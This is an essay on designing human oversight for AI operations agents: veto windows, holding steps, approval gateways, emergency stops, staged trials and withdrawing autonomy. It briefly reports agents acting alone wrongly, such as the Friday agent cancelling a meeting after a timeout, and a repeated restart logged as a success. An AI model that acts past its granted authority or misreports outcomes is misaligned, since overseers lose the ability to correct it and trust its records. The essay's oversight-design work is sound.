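With a veto window, the agent announces a fix and carries it out after a fixed period unless someone objects. The right length depends on when people arrive. In the night-time example, the engineer opens the proposal three minutes after it is ready and finishes the review three minutes later, so a five-minute window would close one minute before the review ends.

| Arrangement at night | Mean wait for a right fix | Proposals that someone finishes reviewing |
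|---|---|---|
| Act-first | 0 | None |
| Five-minute window | 5.0 min | None |
| Seven-minute window | 6.2 min | 84% |
| Four-minute window that stops when someone opens the proposal | 5.7 min | 84% |
| Approve-first | 7.6 min | All |

The five-minute window delays every correct fix and is too short for anyone to check a wrong one properly. In the best design in the table, the agent goes ahead if nobody has opened the proposal after four minutes. If an engineer opens it before then, the countdown stops and the agent waits for an answer, as it would in approve-first.

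Compared with approve-first, this design saves 1.9 minutes on average but loses the reviewer in the 16% of outages in which the first engineer misses the page. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong and reviewers catch half of those. The two arrangements then lead to the same total downtime when a wrong fix adds 240 minutes:

0.16 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 240 ≈ 1.9

The same method gives the other boundaries. The daytime figures assume the engineer arrives 3.5 minutes after being paged, just before the proposal is ready.

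| Time of day | Act-first is best if a wrong fix adds | The window is best if it adds | Approve-first is best if it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Less than 75 min | 75 to 170 min | More than 170 min |
| Night | Less than 135 min | 135 to 240 min | More than 240 min |

If grogginess halved the catch rate at night, the night-time boundaries would double to 270 and 480 minutes. All of these boundaries are only rough for a company that doesn't know its catch rate, but they show that the case for acting first is stronger at night, provided a wrong fix does limited harm.

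A time limit can go badly wrong if the agent isn't fit to make the decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software agents that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which had to tell the others whether its user would attend on time. In the first version, Friday sometimes asked its user and waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. One of the agents then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake because its user hadn't replied in time.

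Scerri and colleagues then worked out when an agent should take a decision back. For an agent that asks a person and acts alone at time T if nobody has replied, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Qₚ − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Qₐ − W(T))

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and S(T) is the chance that none has come by time T. Qₚ is the expected quality of the person's decision and Qₐ that of the agent's, both including losses from mistakes. W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t. The first part covers cases where the person replies, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

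The agent should take back the decision once the expected harm from more waiting exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgement. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and a reply is equally likely in every minute, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long it takes.

With a paged engineer, however, the expected remaining wait can grow as time passes. At the start of the night-time example, the agent can expect a decision in 7.6 minutes on average. If nobody has opened the proposal after four minutes, the first engineer has probably slept through the page, and the remaining wait is 12 minutes. This increase makes a time limit worthwhile. A team should therefore use its own arrival records to set the limit, so that it ends soon after most of the engineers who answer have arrived.

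Scerri and colleagues' estimates also show when asking gains nothing. Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting scored 41.9 on the model's scale of benefits and drawbacks, against 14.8 for acting at once. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both options scored 14.6 because the user was unlikely to reply in time. Waiting indefinitely scored far worse in every case they listed.

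Elastic rejects veto windows altogether and advises teams "don't convert silence into approval". That is good advice for switching to another database. But if rested engineers have agreed in advance that the agent may undo a particular kind of release when nobody answers, the agent is carrying out a decision people have already made. The agreement should name the action and its limits, and the agent should keep paging people after it acts.

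### Holding the fault until someone can decide

Friday could often do better than either waiting or deciding by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, which was less disruptive than cancelling it and gave the user time to reply. An operations agent can similarly add capacity, steer traffic away from a faulty region or switch off a new feature, and then leave the permanent fix to a person.

If such a holding step gets 90% of requests working again, each further minute of waiting does a tenth as much harm as a minute of complete outage. The 7.6-minute wait is then equivalent to 0.8 minutes of complete outage. Giving the engineer 20 minutes to wake up first raises the mean wait to 20.6 minutes, but that is equivalent to only 2.1 minutes of complete outage, so the engineer has time to review the repair properly.

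Nuclear regulators require designers to give operators time in this way. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). When a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start automatically, and the plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes. Designers have to make the automatic systems big enough to last that long, for example by providing enough cooling water. International guidance quoted by ONR suggests 60 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant.

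ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. Operators may still act sooner to start a safety system before it starts itself, or to step in if it fails, but the design should stop them from cancelling one that is working correctly. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as when a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

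An online service can't adopt the 30-minute figure, because a complete outage of that length would exceed the 17-minute allowance in the earlier example. Its designers can still build systems that give people time, instead of expecting them to decide faster. The comparison is limited because a reactor's safety systems perform fixed functions that engineers have analysed in detail, whereas an AI agent chooses what to do. A holding step is most like the nuclear model when the agent has to pick it from a short list of tested actions.

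Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time for a reply helped most when the chance of getting one was neither very low nor very high. For the large meeting with an absent user, postponing lowered the score from 14.6 to 7.7, because the delay annoyed everyone and the user still didn't reply. A holding step likewise makes most sense when a paged engineer is on the way. If the agent has only posted a chat message that nobody will read until morning, the service may have to run in a weakened state all night.

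Another danger is that the agent will keep repeating the same step. An early version of the Friday agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule ignored the nuisance of repeated delays. An agent that restarts a leaking program every hour makes the same mistake. The team should limit how often the agent may repeat a step to contain a fault, and have it page someone when it reaches the limit. Engineers should also check what each step destroys or overloads. A restart erases the memory contents that could reveal a leak, and extra copies of a program may open more connections to a database that is already under strain.

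### Acting first, with software checks

When the agent acts first, it can apply a correct fix without waiting for approval. A person can't prevent a wrong fix, but can limit the harm by noticing it early. If the engineer is paged when the alert fires, they reach the keyboard about three minutes after the agent acts. If the agent only posts a chat message at 3:51 a.m., a wrong fix may go unnoticed for more than four hours. A chat message is enough when the fix works, but the agent should page someone whenever the service doesn't recover.

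Google also puts software checks between an agent's decision and the servers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a safety gateway called Actus, which handles a request in these steps:

1. The agent picks an action from a list of available tools. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into a specific plan.
2. A dry run predicts the result and how far the effects would spread, without changing anything.
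3. Actus checks that the action is aimed at an incident that is still open.
4. It checks for other actions under way at the same time that could conflict.
5. If the risk score is high or the systems are in an unusual state, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the action.
6. Otherwise the action goes ahead, and Actus keeps checking whether it has worked.

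Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button". They can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone across all of Google's systems.

A safeguard like the conflict check might have stopped Malcolm, who deployed a change in Google's fictional outage without telling the engineer in charge, but it would miss other mistakes.

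| Mistake | Likely result at a gateway like Google's |
|---|---|
| Moving traffic to regions that have no room for it | Stopped by the dry run or a capacity check |
| Carrying out a fix after the incident has closed | Stopped by the open-incident check |
| Two agents taking neighbouring servers out of service at once | Stopped by the conflict check |
| Restarting a program when the fault is in its database | Allowed |
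| Restarting a program that will leak memory again | Allowed, and recorded as a success |
| Undoing a release that contained a security fix | Allowed, unless someone has written a check for it |

Microsoft's 3:47 restart shows why a wrong diagnosis can pass checks on the action. The incident is open, nobody else is changing the program and a dry run would correctly predict a brief interruption, but none of this shows whether a restart will fix the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an incident in which Google's AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause and failed to stop the harm. Checks on the action can limit the damage from such a mistake, but a person or another system has to examine the evidence for the diagnosis to find the error.

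The gateway's own rules can be wrong too. Slides published by USENIX (2018) describe an earlier Google service that automatically decided whether a change was safe, and list its own bad configuration as a risk. Under one rule, the service stopped approving a type of change if recent changes of that type had caused trouble. That would be useful with an AI agent, which might otherwise repeat one mistake on 40 services. Under another rule, the service blocked changes that could affect Google's web search if the on-call engineer for search had recently been paged. This is sensible for routine maintenance, but during an outage it could also block the repair, so maintenance and repairs need separate rules.

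Requiring human approval for risky actions also brings back the wait, often in the most serious outages. If the team pages engineers only when a proposal needs approval, the mean wait in the night-time example is 11.6 minutes instead of 7.6.

### Knowing when to step in

An emergency stop helps only if someone knows when to use it. Pilots have long worked with automation that can either ask first or act unless they intervene. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, most often because they wanted control. When time was short, they were busy or the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts by itself. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or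 both.

Pilots don't necessarily prefer the approach that works best. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, they consented to actions they should have refused. The shift in preference under time pressure is also a concern, because engineers may be most willing to let an agent act alone during the large, unfamiliar outages that it handles worst.

Dekker and Woods studied the alternative, in which people leave routine work to others and step in only for exceptions. Aviation planners had proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers intervening when necessary. The researchers gathered four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher around a mock radar display of such airspace. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its crew had reported starting to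 climb.

One controller suggested controlling all the incoming aircraft, but others thought this would cause "a mad scramble". Controlling only the nearest ones might have made matters worse, because nobody could tell what those behind would do. A general warning would have contained little useful information, because the controllers didn't know the silent aircraft's plans. Eventually someone asked, "do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed on an answer, although it had no time limit.

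Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a supervisor has too little evidence to justify taking over and doesn't know how widely to intervene. By the time the evidence is clear, there may be little time left to act. They argue that training can't remove the problem. Their evidence is a discussion among six people about an imaginary system, so it can't show how often real supervisors would fail. But experienced controllers couldn't settle the question even without time pressure.

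They think automatic alarms don't solve it either, because an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late. They cite a 1976 report on automated steel plants, where supervisors didn't know how their actions would interact with the machine's corrections and often let problems grow. An engineer who joins an outage while an agent is still making changes is in a similar position. The engineer should first pause the agent, so that the system stops changing while they find out what the agent has done.

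Dekker and Woods recommend automation that continuously reports how much difficulty it is having, instead of raising a single alarm. An agent could report that it has restarted a program three times in an hour and that each restart has helped for less time than the last. That gives an engineer a much better reason to take over than another "High memory" alert.

Even with better reports, watching an agent and judging when to intervene is harder than answering a specific question. This favours requiring approval first for fixes that take effect gradually or in several stages, because someone would otherwise have to decide midway whether to intervene. The argument is weaker for a restart, which is over in a minute and leaves little to supervise.

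### Matching the arrangement to the action

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that models like Scerri and colleagues' could help today's AI agents decide when to ask a person. The models would have to account for whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone is available. The paper adds that an agent shouldn't gain autonomy at the expense of limits its users have chosen. Scerri and colleagues learned this in practice and let users forbid agents from taking particular actions.

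Most teams don't need software that recalculates the best arrangement for each outage. Scerri and colleagues used a planning system to choose presenters for research meetings, then replaced it with three lines of code because the stakes and response times hardly varied. In tests on past cases, the simple rule made its decisions at nearly the same times as the planning system. A fixed table should also work for a type of fix whose risks are stable, as long as it treats day and night separately.

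The table below is a starting point. It assumes that a wrong restart or an unneeded capacity increase loses a few minutes, a wrong rollback loses about 200 minutes, and a wrong database change loses many hours or causes some permanent loss.

| Action | Day | Night | When to require approval instead, or add a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of a program that stores no data | Approved in advance | Approved in advance, with a page if the service doesn't recover | All copies would restart together, or the last restart didn't last |
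| Add capacity, up to a set cost | Act-first, as a holding step | Act-first, as a holding step, with a page if the service doesn't recover | The extra copies would put more load on a struggling database |
| Undo the latest release | Approve-first | Four-minute veto window that stops when someone opens the proposal | The release changed a database, or other releases have followed it |
| Change or switch a database | Approve-first, by someone who knows the database | Holding step, then approve-first by an awake colleague or an engineer who has had 20 minutes to wake up | Always require approval, and check the backup before acting |

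The entry for rollbacks depends heavily on how a company releases software. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that AI tools are greatly increasing the number of code changes, so going back to the last good version may also remove dozens of unrelated changes, including security fixes. They recommend switches that turn off a single feature. If a company has a switch that reliably affects nothing else, using it by mistake might waste only a few minutes, so the agent could use it without asking.

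A database change should not go ahead at any hour just because nobody vetoed it within a time limit, since silence doesn't confirm that the backup is complete. If no safe holding step exists and each minute of outage is very expensive, the company should pay for an approver who is awake, either on a night shift or in another time zone, before it considers letting the agent decide alone.

The agent also needs a rule for when its first fix doesn't work. In an example from Google Cloud, an engineer approves a restart, and it fails. That approval shouldn't cover whatever the agent tries next. Each new action should be checked against the table, and a fix that combines two actions should follow the stricter of their rules. Undoing a release together with its database change therefore counts as a database change, even if the agent proposes it as a rollback.

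## Trialling and withdrawing permission to act alone

An agent's freedom to act alone should depend on how often it is wrong, which a team can test for one type of fix at a time. Undoing a program's latest release called for approval by day and a veto window at night, provided the release hadn't changed a database. That result assumed that one proposal in ten is wrong and that a wrong rollback adds about 200 minutes of downtime. If a trial shows that the agent is wrong much less often, it could undo these releases without asking.

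There is little published evidence on agents that act alone. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models to run software services. Fourteen only advise people, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes, but neither of these two has evidence from a controlled test in production. A team therefore has to produce its own.

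### Four steps for one type of fix

Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. In their sequence, the agent replays old incidents, observes live ones, acts under supervision, and finally acts alone within limits. An on-call team can adapt this by letting the agent act during the day before letting it act at night.

| Step | What the agent does | What the team must show before going further |
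|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates past incidents from saved data | It names the exact release to undo, and proposes no rollback where one would have been wrong |
| Shadow | Investigates live incidents and records a fix that the engineer doesn't see | Its fixes match answers that people verified afterwards, and arrive early enough to help |
| Working hours | Undoes the release at once while an engineer watches | Service recovers and stays up, the engineer can stop and reverse the action, and errors are rare enough to make approval not worth the wait |
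| Nights | Acts at once and pages someone if service doesn't recover | To keep permission: night results are as good as daytime ones, and the page reaches a person |

A fair replay gives the agent only the information available when the alert fired. Ghosh and colleagues warn that incident reports often include conclusions people reached later, and that the monitoring data may have expired. Replays can also be too easy if they leave out unrelated data. Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, explains that Datadog at first saved only the data closely related to each fault, and its agent did better in replays than in real investigations. When the company rebuilt the replays with unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%.

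The team should replay each incident several times, because a language model may answer differently each time. Barton mentions pass@k, a measure that counts an incident as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. An agent that is right 60% of the time would score 94% with three attempts, but in a live outage its first attempt is the one that matters. The agent should have to succeed on every attempt before the team lets it act alone.

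In the shadow step, the engineer decides without seeing the agent's fix, so agreement is stronger evidence that the fix is right than an approval would be. When they disagree, someone has to work out later whether the agent's fix would have worked, since nobody tried it. The working-hours step then tests what replay and shadow cannot, such as whether the agent's commands do what it expects.

Nights need a separate step because backups may be running, and a bad fix may cause few errors until customers return in the morning. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and AI, lists stable performance across shifts among the evidence it recommends for promotion.

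The permission may be broader than the trial. Microsoft lets customers choose Autonomous mode for a type of incident, not a type of fix, so an agent trialled on rollbacks might apply a different fix. A team can limit this by narrowing the agent's access, and can use Microsoft's preview to see which past incidents a plan would have matched.

### Who decides that a fix was right

Google lets an agent act alone only in narrowly defined situations, and only after sustained, statistically significant success in tests against answers verified by human experts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call these answers Gold data, to distinguish them from labels generated by software. Vague answers don't count, so if the right fix was to roll back a particular version of a program, the agent has to name both the program and the version. Google runs the tests every night on recent incidents and uses the results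 to decide whether to release new versions of the agent. It doesn't publish the success rate it requires, so other companies can copy the method but have to set their own threshold.

On-call engineers supply many of Google's labels. Once an incident is under control, software suggests a description of the fix they used, which they accept, change or reject. By then they know what seemed to work, so their answer is better evidence than an approval given during the outage. But a tired engineer might still accept a wrong description, so a second person should check a sample of the labels.

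Microsoft advises switching to Autonomous mode for fixes that people consistently approve. This is a weaker test because approvers can miss mistakes. If one proposal in ten is wrong and approvers catch a fifth of those, they refuse only 2% of proposals. The agent then has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting 20 approvals in a row.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting an AI system partly based on whether people correct it less often than before. Corrections would also become rarer if reviewers stopped checking carefully, so the paper recommends seeded checks. An on-call team could run these by planting wrong proposals in drills. If approvers catch six of ten planted errors, the team can also use 60% as a rough catch rate in its break-even calculation.

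Recovery doesn't prove that a fix was right. A service may recover after a rollback because a burst of traffic ended at the same moment. Salako and Muhammad (2026) make a similar point about self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a car brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that it needed to brake. The team should count a trial as clean only if the evidence supports the diagnosis and the fault hasn't returned a week or two later.

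### How many clean trials are enough

If each fix has a chance p of being wrong and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, it is close to:

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 470 trials in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1%. At 20 such incidents a month, 300 trials take 15 months and 470 take almost two years.

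After the two to four weeks that Microsoft suggests, the same team would have 10 to 20 trials. Even if all were without errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% after 10 trials or 14% after 20.

But many fixes don't need 300 trials. The table shows the error rate below which approval isn't worth a 7.6-minute wait at night, based on the break-even rule and assuming approvers catch half of all wrong fixes.

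| Extra downtime from a wrong fix | Break-even error rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 25% | 12 | Under 1 month |
| 200 min | 7.6% | 40 | 2 months |
| 780 min | 1.9% | 154 | 8 months |
| 1,520 min | 1% | 300 | 15 months |

The table leaves out quick restarts, because a mistaken one does less harm than waiting for approval. It also leaves out fixes that could destroy data, because these should still need human approval however good the agent's record is.

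During the day, the mean wait is only 4.5 minutes, so the 200-minute rollback needs 67 clean trials instead of 40. Starting with the daytime still makes sense because an engineer who is watching can reverse a wrong fix sooner and reduce the harm.

The bound covers only the conditions that the team tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If about 70 of a team's 300 clean trials took place at night, the night-time bound is 4.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. A team that closes each trial when the alert clears would not be looking thoroughly or for long.

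A team also can't keep restarting the count after each error until it gets a long enough clean run. It can exclude an error if it finds the cause and changes the agent, but then it has to exclude the old version's clean trials too.

### Why pooled and replayed incidents count for less

Ten services with 20 incidents a month each would produce 300 trials in six weeks. But the same model, following the same instructions, makes all the decisions, so one misunderstanding could cause errors on every service. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic. In their model, λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure, and the chance of n clean trials is:

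(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p ÷ (1 − p))^(n − 1)

If trials are independent, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of 300 clean trials in a row. If half of its wrong fixes are followed by another wrong fix (λ = 0.5), the chance rises to 22%, and the team would need about 590 clean trials to have the same confidence.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes why failures cluster. Similar inputs may arrive together, conditions may get steadily harder, or one failure may leave the software in a bad state that causes the next. So if one bad release breaks ten services in an afternoon, the ten rollbacks are closer to one trial than to ten.

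Services also differ, so success on one is only partial evidence about another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much summer testing a self-driving car's winter record can replace. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. That ratio depends on their assumptions and doesn't apply to rollbacks, but it suggests each service needs some trials of its own.

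Replaying old incidents provides trials even faster but has similar problems. The same faults recur, and engineers may have improved the agent by studying those incidents. The archive also overrepresents faults that someone noticed and wrote up. A team should therefore reserve some recent incidents for testing, and not use them to improve the agent. Even a perfect record can't show side effects, because the agent changes nothing in the live system during a replay. Zhao and colleagues hold that a claim about an agent should never go beyond the most realistic stage at which someone has tested it. By that standard, 1,000 successful replays justify moving to the shadow step but not to acting alone at night.

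### When to restore approval

Withdrawing permission should be easier than granting it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, lets any team member reduce an AI system's autonomy without formal approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also allows reductions without authorisation, but requires a person to authorise each increase.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before the agent acts alone again |
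|---|---|---|
| A wrong fix harms customers | Restore approval for that action on every service | Correct the cause, add the incident to the replays and repeat the working-hours step |
| The agent gets a new model, instructions or tools | Restore approval on every service | Replay the full set of incidents, then repeat the shadow step and a supervised trial |
| The system changes, for example by gaining a new database | Restore approval on the affected service | Update the replays and repeat the live steps there |
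| The agent repeats an action on the same fault | Block another attempt and page an engineer | Find the underlying fault, and check whether the record counts the earlier attempts as successes |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) withdrew permission from a conventional automated system after a major outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program interfered with each other and erased the network addresses of a database service in one region. Engineers had to repair the damage because the automation couldn't. AWS then disabled the automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protections. Although only one region had failed, the worldwide shutdown was sensible because a defect in shared software can affect every region that uses it.

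During the same outage, another automated system kept removing healthy equipment from service because its checks were unreliable. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors, and restored it at 2:09 p.m. Permission to act alone can therefore be withdrawn for only a few hours if the cause is temporary.

A new model needs a fresh trial even if it is better on average. Datadog found that some types of investigation improved with Claude Opus 4.5 and others got worse, so it runs its full set of replays on every new model. Zhao and colleagues add that an agent's tools can change while the model's name stays the same. Customers should ask vendors to announce model and tool changes in advance.

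Harmless errors need a different rule. Malik describes automatic demotion for a category of incident when its failure rate passes a limit within a set period. With 20 incidents a month and a true error rate of 1%, a team would see at least one wrong fix in 18% of months, so withdrawing permission after each one would mean doing so about twice a year. Two wrong fixes in a month would be a better trigger, because they would occur less than 2% of the time. But if a new model raised the error rate to 5%, that trigger would still operate in only about one month in four, so counting errors is too slow a way to discover that the model is worse.

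### Keeping approvers reachable

Restoring approval also brings back the wait. If a team has 20 rollbacks a month and 23% happen at night, waiting adds about 104 minutes of downtime a month. If reviewers catch half of the agent's mistakes, approval prevents that much downtime only if the agent would otherwise make slightly more than one mistake a month that causes 200 minutes of downtime. After a serious error, the team may reasonably accept the added downtime until it knows the cause, but it shouldn't keep requiring approval indefinitely out of caution.

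The wait for approval could be much longer if nobody has approved anything for a year. Engineers may have lost the administrator role or left the company, and the paging rules may still be set up for the agent to act. *HAIF* reduces an AI system's autonomy when a team has too few people to check its work. That suits work that can wait, but during an outage it would leave the service down until somebody answered. The team should keep a working rota of approvers for as long as the agent has permission to act alone.

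The team also needs to know what its controls do. In Microsoft's product, pausing a response plan stops sending incidents to the agent, so the team loses the diagnosis as well as the automatic fix, while switching the plan to Review keeps the diagnosis. Deleting a plan doesn't halt investigations already under way, so the team also needs an emergency stop in case the agent is doing harm.

A team can keep approvers in practice by sending a random tenth of daytime rollbacks for approval even when the agent has permission to act. At a mean wait of 4.5 minutes, this adds about half a minute to the average daytime outage. It also regularly tests paging, the approver's access and the approval button, and lets the team keep comparing recovery with and without approval on a small sample.
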